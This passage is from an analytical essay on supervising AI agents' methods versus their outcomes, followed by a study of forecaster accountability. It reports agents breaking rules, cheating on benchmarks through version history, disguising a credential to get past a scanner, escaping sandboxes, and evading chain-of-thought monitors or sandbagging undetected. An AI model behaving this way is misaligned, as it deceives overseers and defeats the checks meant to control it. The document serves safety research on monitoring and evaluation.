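Suppose two agents both write "I opened each file individually", but only one of them did. A reward based only on that text gives both the same score, so training does not favor the honest agent.

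Shin goes further and concludes that agents will, on average, claim more compliance than they deliver. The three assumptions don't imply this, because an agent that never promised anything and always complied would also satisfy them. To get this gap, Shin adds that training rewards promises and that shortcuts take less effort. Both are reasonable guesses about many systems, but they make the gap likely under certain conditions, which doesn't support the paper's claim that it is "structurally inevitable".

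The second assumption fits training in which people compare two written answers. It doesn't fit training in which the developer runs the agent's code against tests, as DeepSeek did. But the invoice shortcut showed that a reward based on tests has the same blind spot, so the useful part of the theorem also applies in some cases that don't meet its assumptions.

The other theorem relies on the data processing inequality, a standard result in information theory which says that no amount of analysis can extract information that a message doesn't contain. Shin takes the agent's behaviour, subtracts the best prediction of it that the text allows, and shows that a reader of the text can't recover the remainder. To prove this, Shin assumes that the remainder is statistically independent of the text.

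That assumption is much stronger than it sounds. Suppose that agents who write detailed reports comply 80% of the time and agents who write vague ones comply 40% of the time. If compliance counts as 1 and non-compliance as 0, subtracting the expected rate leaves a remainder of 0.2 or −0.8 after a detailed report, and 0.6 or −0.4 after a vague one. The assumption fails because the remainder depends on the kind of report. For a yes-or-no measure of compliance, it holds only if the text gives no clue about compliance or settles the matter completely. Shin has assumed the conclusion in the first case, and in the second there is nothing left to detect because the text already shows whether the agent complied.

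Text may give useful clues about how an agent worked, but honest work and a shortcut can produce the same sentence, and careful reading can't then tell them apart. An auditor who has to be certain needs the log. Shin's experiments support that advice even without the theorem.

### Newer agents and rules they find for themselves

Shin says that none of about 75 earlier benchmarks checked whether an AI followed the user's procedure, but the claim to be first is doubtful. *OctoBench*, which appeared in January 2026, had already compared the full trajectories of coding agents with a checklist of rules to catch violations even when the result looked correct.

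Shin's six models also date from 2024 and 2025. *Unfinished-Bench* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) tested twelve newer open-weight models in simulated organisations with staff lists, internal documents and work tools. In each of 97 scenarios, the agent could fully complete its task only by breaking a rule, such as one requiring two signatures before a payment. Nobody was available to approve an exception, so the only way to comply was to leave the task unfinished and report back. Code checked the logs and the system's final state to see whether the agent had touched anything it was supposed to leave alone.

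The agents broke a rule 4.7% of the time when the user stated it and 32.2% of the time when the same rule appeared in an internal document. When Lee and colleagues told the agents to finish the task and sent them back to work up to six times if they stopped early, the rates rose to 8.5% and 43.6%.

Agents rarely broke a rule because they had missed it. In 98.3% of the document-rule violations under this pressure, the rule had appeared on the agent's screen before it first used a work tool. In 87 of 98 such violations sampled, the agent had written down the rule in its reasoning before breaking it, which suggests that developers could catch many violations by monitoring written reasoning.

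These results aren't directly comparable with Shin's, because Shin's agents could have obtained the same result by the slower method. But the new results suggest that most newer agents obey a restriction the user states clearly, and that the greater danger is rules the user doesn't state. Individual models also varied widely around the averages. With document rules and pressure to finish, GLM 5.3 broke the rule in 1.0% of runs and gpt-oss-120b in 89.7%.

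### Passes that fail a second inspection

Researchers have also checked how agents passed existing benchmarks. *Beyond Task Completion* (Cao, Driouich and Thomas, 2026) did this with τ-bench, in which an agent handles requests from a simulated customer of an airline or an online shop. An agent could pass by leaving the database in the right state, even if it had skipped a required check or invented a policy.

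Cao and colleagues kept a pass only if the agent also met six conditions. It had to follow the company's rules, describe those rules correctly, do what it claimed to have done, report data accurately, respect the customer's wishes and answer their questions.

| Agent | Setting | Passes | Passes that meet all six conditions | Share of passes lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | Shop | 79% | 58% | 27% |
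| GPT-5 | Airline | 60% | 44% | 27% |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking | Shop | 61% | 27% | 56% |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking | Airline | 48% | 30% | 38% |
| Mistral-Large-3 | Shop | 68% | 16% | 76% |
| Mistral-Large-3 | Airline | 40% | 9% | 78% |

The conditions change the ranking as well as the scores. In the shop, Mistral passes more often than Kimi, but Kimi has more passes that meet all six conditions. A company choosing between them by pass rate would have picked the one that more often misled customers or broke the rules.

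Only some of the lost passes involved forbidden actions. In the airline setting, actions against company policy made up between 24% and 35% of each agent's faults. Most of the rest were false or missing statements, such as a made-up flight detail or a promise the agent did not keep. These faults matter to customers, but they differ from reaching the right result by a forbidden route. The method also disqualifies a pass for any single fault, however small.

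*Willful Disobedience* (Sharma, Barke and Zorn, 2026) describes a program that extracts rules from an agent's instructions and checks the agent's record against them. In one airline case, the agent correctly cancelled a customer's two duplicate bookings and got full marks on the benchmark. The program deducted 15 points out of 100 for three faults. The agent had told the customer that her itinerary "now makes more sense", which broke a rule against subjective comments. It had also written to her in the same message as a tool call, and had not checked that the cancellations went through. Only the missing check could have harmed her. In a headline count of "successes with a violation", this case would count the same as one in which an agent issued a refund without authority.

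Luo, Luu and colleagues (2026), in *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents*, use a stricter definition. They audited 3,810 passing runs and recorded a violation only if they had evidence that the agent had knowingly used a trick to get around the test and had affected its grade or tried to. On SWE-Bench Pro, a set of software repair tasks, agents often found the official solution in the project's version history.

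Violation rates on that benchmark changed sharply from one model to the next. GPT-5.6 Sol had a violation in at least one passing run on 71 of 104 tasks (68%), which fits METR's experience with that model. Its successor, GPT-6 Astra, had none across 96 tasks. Among Anthropic's models, the rate rose from 24% for Opus 4.7 to 73% for Fable 5, then fell to 11% for Fable 5.1.

Part of such a fall could be an artefact, because a model that stops cheating may fail the task instead and no longer be counted. Luo and colleagues therefore looked at only the 36 tasks that both Fable models passed, where violations still fell from 24 to 4. But the runs differed in how easily agents could reach the project history and the internet, so the later models may have had fewer opportunities to cheat. In its post on GPT-5.6 Sol, METR also suggested that if later models show much less misbehaviour, they may have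 learned to evade detection. A rate of zero doesn't show which of these explanations is right.

### When an unexpected route is legitimate

An agent that departs from the expected method isn't necessarily wrong, and may have found a better one. Cao and colleagues found τ-bench tasks whose definitions left out legitimate ways to solve them, so an agent could lose marks for a good solution. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (2026) audits 150 runs that benchmarks had scored as failures, to separate the agents' mistakes from broken tasks and wrong verdicts.

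A strict check of how an agent did its work can be too harsh or too lenient. *DMAIC-Bench* (2026) tests agents on multi-stage data analysis. In a sample of cases where the right decision was not to proceed, a strict check accepted 17% of the agents' work, while experts who judged its substance accepted 50%. Where the right decision was to proceed, the strict check accepted 90% and the experts 75%.

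Whether a departure from the expected method is a violation depends mostly on why the method matters. If a user wants to find spelling mistakes in fifty files, a batch tool that finds them all is an improvement. If an auditor must testify that someone examined every file, the same tool defeats the purpose even if it finds every error, because the method is part of the result the user wants. An explicit instruction is the simplest sign that the method matters in this way. Auditors are therefore justified in enforcing what the user or the organisation wrote down, but they have a weaker case when they compare an agent's steps with a plan that a researcher or another model thought natural.

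### The cost and reliability of an audit

Auditing also takes a lot of work. When one of the agents that Lee and colleagues tested was under pressure to finish, its typical run contained 41 tool calls. At ten minutes per run, a person would need about 16 working weeks to read the 3,810 passes in the Scale AI audit by Luo and colleagues. Code can check a log with almost no effort, but only for rules about things the log records, such as whether a file changed. For other rules, researchers mostly use language models as judges.

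Those judges also have weaknesses. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) reports that confident claims of success systematically mislead them, whatever the agent achieved. In the τ-bench study, GPT-5 was both the judge and one of the agents. Cao and colleagues read all 131 airline passes that it had rejected and confirmed about 94 to 95% of its verdicts, but this check could not detect violations that the judge missed in the passes it accepted.

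Human auditors disagree too. When two of the Scale AI researchers independently labelled 39 passing runs, they agreed in 34 cases on whether the agent had earned its pass. The same person took the stricter view in all five disagreements, so any violation rate depends partly on how strict the auditor is.

A judge that works well on agents that often break rules may work badly on agents that rarely do. Suppose a judge catches 90% of violations and wrongly flags 5% of runs without one. If 500 of 1,000 passing runs contain a violation, the judge raises 475 flags and 95% of them are right. If only 50 contain one, it raises about 93 flags and fewer than half are right. As agents improve, people spend more time on false alarms for each real violation they find.

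As with any monitor, one confirmed violation can be enough to prompt a repair. Luo and colleagues made such repairs in three case studies. Blocking only the route an agent had used wasn't enough, because the same protected information could still be available by another route. The researchers therefore had agents make new attempts at the repaired tasks and audited the passing attempts by the original standard. No attempt against the final repairs reached the protected information, and the judges found every new passing attempt legitimate.

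## Watching a model's reasoning and actions without training on what is seen

A developer who learns that an agent cheated can fix the test, or can use the finding in training so that the agent loses reward for cheating. Training on the finding makes the record of the agent's reasoning and actions less trustworthy as evidence, though it looks more thorough than fixing the test.

Many current models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. A model that plans to look up the hidden answers may say so there. As long as no reward depends on that text, the model gains nothing by leaving the plan out, so the text is less likely to become misleading. OpenAI's *CoT Monitoring* (2025) found that penalising a model for suspicious reasoning can remove that reasoning from the text without ending the behaviour. It also found that agents discovered more complex and less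 detectable hacks as OpenAI scaled up its training. Until then, the only general remedy had been for people to watch the agents, and the researchers doubted that people could keep up. An automated monitor that reads the reasoning might keep up, provided the reasoning stays informative.

### One bad version in 91

Keeping the findings out of the reward doesn't remove all the pressure, because developers also use them to choose which models to keep. Suppose a developer has 100 candidate versions of a model, of which 10 misbehave. A monitor flags 9 of the 10 and raises no false alarms. Discarding those 9 leaves 91 versions, including the bad one the monitor missed.

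The chance that a version picked at random misbehaves has fallen from 10% to 1.1%. But the monitor, which caught 90% of the bad versions in the original group, catches none of the bad versions that remain, so running it again on the version chosen for release adds no reassurance.

A clean result also means less when misbehaviour is common. If 90 of the 100 versions had misbehaved and the monitor had flagged 81 of them, 9 of the 19 unflagged versions would be bad. All 19 would have the same clean record as the 91 unflagged versions in the first case.

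Retraining flagged versions is riskier than discarding them. Suppose the developer retrains the 9 flagged versions until the monitor stops flagging them, but this ends the misbehaviour in only 6 and hides it in the other 3. Now 4 versions in 100 misbehave undetected. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* warns that selecting against the reward hacking developers observe may push a model towards kinds they are more likely to miss. Redwood Research is a nonprofit that studies how to keep untrustworthy AI systems under control.

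A second check can find what the first one missed if its errors are independent of the first's. If it also catches 90% of bad versions, it has a 90% chance of catching the one bad version left among the 91. Two language models that read the same reasoning will probably miss many of the same problems, so the second check should use different evidence, such as tool logs or the model's internal activity.

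The developer also has to avoid using the second check to select versions. Otherwise every version that survives will have passed that check too, and nobody will have an estimate of what both checks miss. The developer can still use a finding to investigate how the fault arose, repair the tests or improve the first monitor. Cancelling a release because of a finding would also be sensible. Strictly speaking that is selection, but doing it once reduces the check's independence only a little, whereas running the check on every candidate until one passes removes most of it.

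OpenAI made a choice of this kind in September 2026, when it scrapped the release of GPT-6.1 Astra. According to the *Wall Street Journal*, as quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, the model did worse than GPT-6 Astra on alignment tests, was less honest about which actions it had taken, and more often pushed ahead without asking permission. OpenAI hopes to train later models from the same base. If it keeps adjusting them until they pass the same tests, passing will be weaker evidence of alignment than it would have been the first time.

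In November OpenAI also signed agreements with four outside assessors: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* reports that six people from Apollo will work inside the company for four months. They will examine whether training rewarded models for subverting safeguards, and whether the reasoning behind any subversion would be detectable. Goodfire will study the models' internal activity. OpenAI can't easily repeat a four-month investigation on a hundred candidate models, so it is less likely to overuse the investigation as a test for choosing among them. The assessors still depend on OpenAI for access, and Mowshowitz points out that they will get less than the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had pledged.

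### Keeping the reasoning away from the graders

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, says developers should have structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier reinforcement learning run. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, the guidelines also say that automated graders, the programs or models that score attempts during training, should not see a model's step-by-step reasoning, but that developers should tune them to penalise models that exploit the test environment.

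OpenAI is therefore keeping the reasoning out of the reward while still rewarding or penalising actions. A good argument for treating the two differently is that a model can cheat without writing about it, but it can't read a hidden answer file without taking an action to open it. Penalties for actions can still favour better-disguised actions, as in the invoice example, so the separation protects the reasoning as evidence but doesn't stop a model from gaming the action score.

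The rule against training on what is monitored is hard to follow. Redwood Research describes three cases at Anthropic. The company seems not to have decided whether to keep Claude Opus 4's reasoning away from the training signal. A technical error later exposed a very small share of Opus 4.6's reasoning to that signal near the end of training. Another error exposed the reasoning in about 8% of training episodes for Claude Mythos Preview, and also affected Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. Anthropic disclosed these problems itself, and its risk report does not rely much on readable reasoning.

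Redwood Research suggests that someone could have inspected 100 random samples of exactly what the graders received. If 8% of all samples contained reasoning, the chance that none of those 100 did would be about one in 4,000. The same inspection would have had at most a 1% chance of finding the earlier error, which affected fewer than one sample in 10,000. An automated test could check more records by altering only the reasoning in each one and seeing whether the reward changes.

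In the same post, Redwood Research praised OpenAI for apparently avoiding the mistake. OpenAI then built a system to scan its past training runs and found that some of its graders had been given the reasoning too. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* examines OpenAI's claim that this probably did little damage. OpenAI's main evidence was that access to the reasoning made no measurable difference to the graders' rewards, and that a score for how easily a monitor could detect problems stayed about constant during the affected training. For one model, GPT-5.4 Instant, OpenAI also repeated the training and found the score unaffected.

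The reviewer says this evidence removes about 80% of the extra concern he would otherwise have had about deploying the models. His remaining concern is a possible small effect on something rare. For GPT-5.4 Thinking, the affected grader scored 1.5% of trajectories. If the model had mentioned a dangerous goal in one in a thousand of those, and the grader had penalized it only in those cases, the penalty would have applied to about 15 trajectories in a million. The model might have stopped mentioning the goal while the general score stayed the same. Frontier training runs are so large that even this fraction could amount to more training than most published experiments use.

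The reviewer thinks it unlikely, perhaps a 3% chance, that the models learned to leave out such things. Even if they did, he thinks a model's reasoning would probably still reveal an attempt to do serious damage, but it would no longer provide evidence of a bad goal before the model acted on it.

Hiding the reasoning from graders may not be enough. Training that rewards only a model's outputs can also change its written reasoning, and a new model trained on an older model's outputs may inherit the older one's habits. The reviewer therefore thinks it would be a mistake to focus too heavily on accidental grading. His argument gives reason to doubt that the grader rule is a guarantee, but the rule still removes one direct source of pressure and takes little effort.

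### From single actions to whole trajectories

Reading actions one at a time can miss a plan spread across many of them. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model the company tested internally on tasks lasting hours or days. On one task, the model tried to recover other systems' private solutions from the evaluation software. A scanner detected an access credential and blocked the attempt, so the model disguised the credential. Each step could look acceptable, although nobody would have approved the whole sequence. The model also wrote, in its reasoning and to the user, that it was trying to get around the scanner.

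OpenAI paused access to the model and built a monitor that reads the trajectory as it grows. The monitor can pause a session and alert the user, who can let the work continue if it was a false alarm. The company then replayed some situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more than before, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be low-severity. It gave no detection rate, and "low-severity" seems generous for one of the misses, a command that timed out before it ran but would have killed every process the model had permission to stop.

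After its agents broke into Hugging Face in July, OpenAI extended this monitoring to more of its training. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes detectors that inspect a model's internal activity at every token and pass suspicious cases to automated investigators that use more compute. Staff are expected to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that an alarm about a critical security boundary is false. The monitoring adds roughly 20% to the compute needed to run the models it covers.

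By late October the system had four layers, according to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents*. OpenAI sends a random 5% of the activity that passes the first screening to the next layer anyway, to estimate what the first layer misses. If the next layer found 3 real incidents in that sample, about 60 would have passed the first screening, and more if the next layer also missed some. OpenAI can use these findings to improve the detectors without training the model on them. Frontier reinforcement learning runs and internal traffic from Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, skip the first screening and go straight to an AI reviewer.

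OpenAI tested the system on a simulation of the Hugging Face incident. The Tribune's *OpenAI expands AI safety monitoring after agents breach restricted environments* reports that the system could have raised the alarm about 30 minutes after the agents first escaped, more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face. OpenAI built the system knowing what that incident looked like, so a new case is better evidence. When a model reached the live internet from an isolated environment in September, the monitoring flagged it within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing it three minutes later.

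### Less informative reasoning in GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI uses "monitorability" to mean how reliably monitors can detect mistakes or unsafe behaviour from a model's reasoning and actions. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026), OpenAI says it measures monitorability during training and again before deployment.

In an earlier post on whether models can control their written reasoning, OpenAI called that reasoning generally interpretable and easy to monitor. The system card for GPT-6 Astra, as quoted in The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*, calls the model's decrease in monitorability "substantial". OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) says Astra has more control over its reasoning than GPT-5.6 Sol and is less likely to include incriminating information in it. When testers pushed Astra to evade monitoring, it could deliberately underperform in evaluations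 without detection, and it sometimes evaded the monitors on sabotage tasks. OpenAI found no sign of reasoning hidden in ordinary-looking text.

These tests mostly show what Astra can do when someone tells it to hide, and OpenAI's other evaluations suggest that Astra breaks security and safety restrictions less often than Sol. The company concludes that it needs ways to audit models beyond reading their reasoning.

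A model's design can also make its reasoning less visible. Astra uses looped Transformers, which pass information through the same layers several times and so can do more computation before writing the next token. Fortune (2026) reports that several safety experts worried less about Astra itself than about other companies copying the technique and taking it further, until nobody could read their models' reasoning. One of them, former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, urged the company to lead work on an industry standard for monitorability.

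OpenAI has since proposed monitorability as the first of a set of shared safety checks, according to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), an AI-assisted news summary. The proposal does not set a threshold. A required score would encourage companies to keep their models' reasoning readable, but also to train for whatever the test measures. Regulators would then need a second test of monitorability that companies couldn't train for.

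### The case for training faults away

If a developer relies on monitoring and never trains a fault away, the fault stays in the model and the monitor has to catch it every time. OpenAI calls alignment the primary lever against misbehaviour and monitoring an additional layer.

Suppose a model misbehaves in one session out of a thousand and a monitor catches 90% of these incidents. Over a million sessions, it catches 900 and misses 100. The developer could train the model on the monitor's findings, which might make misbehaviour rarer but also harder to detect:

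| | Incidents | Detection rate | Flagged | Missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training on the findings | 1,000 | 90% | 900 | 100 |
| Training, small loss of detection | 500 | 85% | 425 | 75 |
| Training, larger loss | 500 | 80% | 400 | 100 |
| Training, severe loss | 500 | 70% | 350 | 150 |

The number of flags falls by more than half in all three cases with training, and it falls most in the case where the monitor misses the most incidents. Missed incidents matter most if the monitor can stop a session in time. But if it flags incidents only after the harm is done, the flagged incidents matter too, and halving the total number of incidents may be worth some loss of detection.

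In a simulation on more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received roughly half as many flags for more serious misbehaviour as Sol. Astra is also harder for monitors to read, so part of that drop could be missed incidents. Missed incidents could explain the whole drop only if the monitors were about half as likely to catch an incident with Astra as with Sol, and OpenAI's separate tests of whether Astra respects security boundaries point to a real improvement.

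Developers can often remove a fault without using the monitor's verdict as a reward. OpenAI found that its long-running model became worse at remembering instructions as a session went on, so it trained that ability directly. The model then stayed within its limits for longer. The company also turned observed failures into new evaluations and says that improving on them led to safer behaviour in use. This still puts some pressure on the model, and the new evaluations will gradually lose value as developers use them to choose between versions, but the pressure is weaker than when a monitor scores every attempt. When a log records that a model opened a forbidden file, a grader can also penalise that action without seeing the reasoning.

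These replies don't cover a fault that appears only in the reasoning. If a model writes that it would like to deceive its users but does nothing about it, there is no action to penalise. The developer can look for the cause in the training data or withhold the model, but both are slow and expensive. Penalising the sentence in training would be quicker, but if the sentence then disappeared, the developer couldn't tell whether the intention had gone too.

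## Forecasters judged on their reasoning or on their accuracy

An employer can grade people on their results or on their methods, just as a developer can grade a model. Psychologists call the first outcome accountability and the second process accountability. The National Academies' *Intelligence Analysis* (2011) defines accountability in terms of "who must answer to whom for what", under which rules and with what consequences.

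Laboratory experiments had mostly favoured judging people on their reasoning (process accountability) over judging them on their results (outcome accountability). *Accountability and adaptive performance under uncertainty* (Chang, Atanasov and colleagues, 2017) compared the two over ten months with 1,850 people who forecast world events. Those graded on accuracy made more accurate forecasts than those graded on reasoning.

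### The earlier evidence for grading the method

*Process Versus Outcome Accountability* (Patil, Vieider and Tetlock, 2014) reviews the laboratory work. People who expected to explain their method were less inclined to keep investing in a failing choice than people judged on their results. They also gave better-calibrated probabilities and searched for information more thoroughly. Psychologists offered two main explanations. Pressure to be right may raise stress until thinking becomes rigid, and a demand for results gives no guidance on how to get them, which two of the researchers compared to shouting "get a hit" at a baseball batter.

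But Patil and colleagues doubt that these experiments resemble a workplace. In most of the experiments, participants didn't know what the evaluators would consider a good method, so they looked for reasoning they could defend to anyone, which meant thinking carefully. An employee with a written procedure can just follow it, even if it is a bad one. Many participants graded on method also expected an interview about their thinking, while some of those graded on results got only a bonus for doing well. The interview may have made people feel respected, which could account for part of the benefit.

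The tasks were also mostly stable ones, where good practice fairly reliably gave good results. They usually lasted a single session, so nobody had time to learn from mistakes.

### A hundred points for good method

The tournament ran from August 2014 to June 2015, with funding from IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence services. It had 137 questions, such as whether Russia would officially annex more Ukrainian territory before 1 January 2015. Forecasters gave probabilities, wrote justifications and could update both until each question closed.

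All 1,850 people in the main experiment first took 90 minutes of training. It taught them to look up how often similar events had happened, revise forecasts as news arrived, review past mistakes and consider who held power in a given situation. Chang and colleagues then randomly assigned 619 people to outcome accountability, 609 to process accountability and 622 to a hybrid of the two. About two thirds worked in teams, which made no significant difference to the effects of accountability.

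The researchers told the outcome group to be as accurate as possible, using any method they liked. They told the process group that only the quality of their forecasting process would count, and that bad luck on a question couldn't lower their score. For the hybrid group, accuracy and process counted equally.

The process score ran from 0 to 100. Half of it came from four kinds of behaviour:

- how often a forecaster made or updated a forecast on each question
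- how many links she put in her justifications
- how often she clicked on news stories on the site
- how many "key comments" she wrote, meaning justifications she had picked out as especially useful

Chang and colleagues chose the behaviours in the score because these had been associated with accuracy in the previous three years of the tournament. Forecasters knew roughly how the researchers had built the score but not which behaviours it included. Manheim recommends this kind of secrecy as a guard against gaming.

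The other half came from forecasters elsewhere in the tournament, who had the same training and weren't competing with the people they rated. Without seeing the author's name or probability, they rated each key comment from 1 to 5 on how useful it was and how insightfully it applied the training. Each comment got about 11 ratings. The researchers threw out comments that contained only text from a drop-down menu, about 60% of which came from one person.

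Process forecasters got their scores monthly, along with examples of good justifications. The paper's supplement, *Supplementary Examples and Analyses*, reproduces a feedback letter to this group. The letter's first paragraph says they will be judged on accuracy, but the rest is about process, so the reference to accuracy may be a mistake. If the letter was sent in this form, some process forecasters may have tried harder to be accurate than the researchers intended, which would have made the groups more alike.

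### Scoring a forecast

The accuracy measure was the Brier score. For each possible answer, it takes the difference between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 if that answer was right, 0 if wrong), squares it, and adds up the results. A perfect forecast scores 0 and the worst possible scores 2.

One question asked whether anyone would officially announce a no-fly zone over part of Syria before 1 March 2015. Nobody did. A forecaster who had put the chance at 30%, and so gave 70% to "no", would score

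(0 − 0.3)² + (1 − 0.7)² = 0.09 + 0.09 = 0.18

If she had lowered the 30% to 15%, she would have scored 0.045. Chang and colleagues scored forecasts for every day that a question was open and averaged the daily scores, so an early correction improved the average more than a late one.

A forecaster can't expect to gain by misreporting what she believes. Suppose she thinks an event has a 30% chance. If she reports 30%, her expected score is 0.3 × 0.98 + 0.7 × 0.18 = 0.42. Reporting 10% to look decisive or 50% to hedge raises it to 0.50, which is worse. She also has no practical way to influence the events she forecasts, such as whether Russia annexes territory. Managers often assume that results are harder to game than methods, according to Patil and colleagues, and that was largely true in this tournament, where the outcome metric was about as close to the goal as a metric can be.

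### Accuracy in each group

Chang and colleagues averaged the forecasts within each group and scored the average on 135 questions. For each score, the last column of the table gives the probability that someone would have to put on the right answer to every two-option question to get the same score.

| Graded on | Brier score (lower is better) | Equivalent probability on the right answer |
|---|---|---|
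| Accuracy | 0.277 | 63% |
| Accuracy and process | 0.297 | 61% |
| Process | 0.330 | 59% |
| *Separate platform:* accuracy | 0.282 | 62% |
| *Separate platform:* nothing | 0.411 | 55% |

The process group did 0.23 standard deviations worse than the outcome group and 0.15 worse than the hybrid group. Both differences are small but statistically significant.

On the separate platform, the gap between forecasters graded on accuracy and those graded on nothing is larger, at 0.49 standard deviations, but harder to interpret. Forecasters there had joined through press coverage and faced fewer entry requirements. Those graded on nothing also received no training or feedback, so the gap can't be attributed to accountability alone, and the paper is inconsistent about whether forecasters were assigned to groups purely at random. Chang and colleagues estimate that, compared with no accountability,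 outcome accountability helped about twice as much as process accountability. That estimate is rough at best because it combines results from two differently recruited sets of people.

Differences between individuals were weaker than differences between group averages. On the Brier score, people graded on process were only slightly less accurate than people graded on accuracy. The two groups did not differ significantly on a second measure, the absolute distance between forecast and result. About 80% of the process and hybrid groups stayed to the end, compared with 85% of the outcome group. This difference in dropout could have shifted the comparison in an unknown direction.

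Chang and colleagues expected process accountability to help at first and hold people back later. They thought the guidelines would steer beginners away from common errors. But individuals in the two groups were about equally accurate on the earliest questions, and by the latest questions the process group's Brier score was about 0.04 worse.

The process group's average also fell further behind the outcome group's while a question was open. A model in *Accountability and adaptive performance under uncertainty* estimates that the gap grew by 0.042 between a question's opening and its close. The outcome group apparently made better use of news as it came in.

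The hybrid group did nearly as well as the outcome group. The researchers found no significant difference between individual forecasters in the two groups at any stage of the season. They describe the groups as on a par throughout, which is slightly generous, because the hybrid group's average forecast fell behind by 0.032 over the life of a question. Earlier research had suggested that people with two goals might neglect one of them or put off deciding, but neither problem seems to have hurt accuracy much.

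### More diligence without more accuracy

The process group followed the guidelines more diligently. When people submitted a forecast, they could tick which of ten training concepts they had used, and in all three groups, those who ticked more were more accurate. Yet the process group, which had the strongest incentive to apply the concepts, was the least accurate of the three.

This looks like causal Goodhart. Careful, interested forecasters may both apply more concepts and forecast better, but paying people to apply concepts produces more of the behaviour without making anyone more careful or interested. The supplement's figures suggest that applying more concepts could have improved accuracy only slightly. Each additional concept per forecast was associated with an improvement of 0.04 standard deviations in accuracy, and the process group was 0.098 standard deviations behind. To catch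 up, its members would have had to report about two and a half more concepts per forecast, when the average across all groups was 1.6. This estimate assumes that applying concepts improves accuracy, which the correlation can't establish.

The guidelines may also have been weak that year. Chang and colleagues defend them by noting that the training had improved accuracy in earlier experiments. But in the same tournament, the average forecast of people who were graded on accuracy and had no training scored 0.269, no worse than the 0.277 of the trained outcome group. A process score based on more useful guidelines might have done better. The researchers acknowledge that they tried only one version of each system, and that a critic could blame the process group's result on guidelines that were vague, wrong or burdensome.

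Feedback differed between the groups too. Outcome forecasters got an accuracy score whenever one of their questions closed, about three times a month. Process forecasters learned what had happened but didn't get a detailed breakdown of their accuracy until the season ended. The experiment changed both what people could easily learn and what they were trying to achieve, and its results don't show how much each change contributed. An employer who graded people on process but also showed them their accuracy every week might get a different result.

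### Explanations that helped other people

Process accountability was better at spreading useful knowledge. When outside raters read a comment, they could update their own forecasts and credit the comment for the change. They did so for 10.6% of readings of comments from the process group, 9.9% for the hybrid group and 8.2% for the outcome group. About 85% of these updates made the rater more accurate, and the average improvement was similar across groups. Per 1,000 readings, comments therefore led to about 90 improved forecasts for the process group, 84 for the hybrid group and 70 for the outcome group.

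Comments from the process and hybrid groups also got higher usefulness ratings, mostly because they were longer and applied more of the training. Rewarding length encourages padding, as it did in the models trained on summed step scores. The forecasters' longer comments don't seem to have been padded, because updates based on them improved accuracy as much as updates based on other comments. It probably helped that the raters were making their own forecasts, which gave them a reason to care whether a comment was good.

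For an organisation that wants both accurate forecasts and explanations that others can use, the hybrid looks like the best of the three. It closed about 60% of the accuracy gap between the process and outcome groups, and kept about 70% of the process group's advantage in persuading readers to update. Chang and colleagues tried only equal weights, so it is unclear whether a different mix would have done better.

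### Why the laboratory result did not carry over

Part of the explanation is probably how soon and how clearly the forecasters found out whether they had been right. A single result is weak evidence of skill. Suppose an event has a 30% chance of happening, and one forecaster says 30% while an overconfident one says 10%. The overconfident forecaster gets the better score whenever the event doesn't happen, which is 70% of the time, so someone learning from that one question would usually learn the wrong lesson. Over 100 such independent questions, the overconfident forecaster has less than a 2% chance of doing as well as the other. The tournament had more than 130 questions with clear answers, and people saw results throughout the season. In a typical laboratory session, people faced the pressure of being judged on results but got little chance to learn from them.

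Even good feedback may not help when outcomes depend mostly on chance. *Accounting For The Situational Context Of Accountability* (2017), a dissertation supervised by Tetlock, found that holding people accountable generally didn't improve judgement on highly random or politically charged tasks, and sometimes made it worse.

The other likely reason is that good methods change as conditions change. The process score rewarded habits that had worked in the previous three years. That is sensible when the task is stable, because sticking to the approved method avoids many mistakes. But when the task changes, a forecaster may stick to the method after it has stopped working, because it gives her a defence if things go badly. Patil and colleagues describe how best practices can become rituals in this way. A forecaster graded on accuracy has no such defence, so she has more reason to try something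 else.

Laboratory studies also give some support to the idea that the better kind of accountability depends on the task. De Langhe, Van Osselaer and Wierenga (2011), in *The effects of process and outcome accountability on judgment process and performance*, found that process accountability improved judgement on fairly simple tasks but not on more complex ones. Sharon, Drach-Zahavy and Srulovici (2022), in *The Effect of Outcome vs. Process Accountability-Focus on Performance*, pooled nine experiments, including the tournament, and found no significant overall difference between the two kinds of accountability. When they split the experiments by complexity, outcome accountability did better on the six complex tasks, by 0.48 standard deviations, and process accountability did better on the three simple ones, by 0.96.

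That split is suggestive, but the evidence for it is weak. Results still varied widely within each set, and the simple tasks included coming up with ideas for a new product. The raters gave that task the lowest possible score for complexity, though many people who have tried it would disagree.

No experiment here varied the speed of feedback or the stability of the environment while holding everything else constant, so both explanations are plausible but untested. Even so, they are a reason to treat the tournament as evidence against any general claim that people do better when graded on process, but not against Ought's narrower case for supervising steps when outcomes arrive too late or never. Chang and colleagues expect process accountability to work best where coordination matters most or where standard practice reliably leads to good results. They also suggest that people under a hybrid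 system may be best placed to write new guidelines, since they have to explain their methods and also find out whether those methods worked.

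## Software teams that produce more code with AI without seeing where the work goes

Forecasters in the tournament learned within months whether they had been right. Software developers rarely get such clear feedback on their AI tools, because nobody does the same job twice, once with AI and once without. In early 2025, a group of experienced developers thought AI was speeding them up when it was slowing them down.

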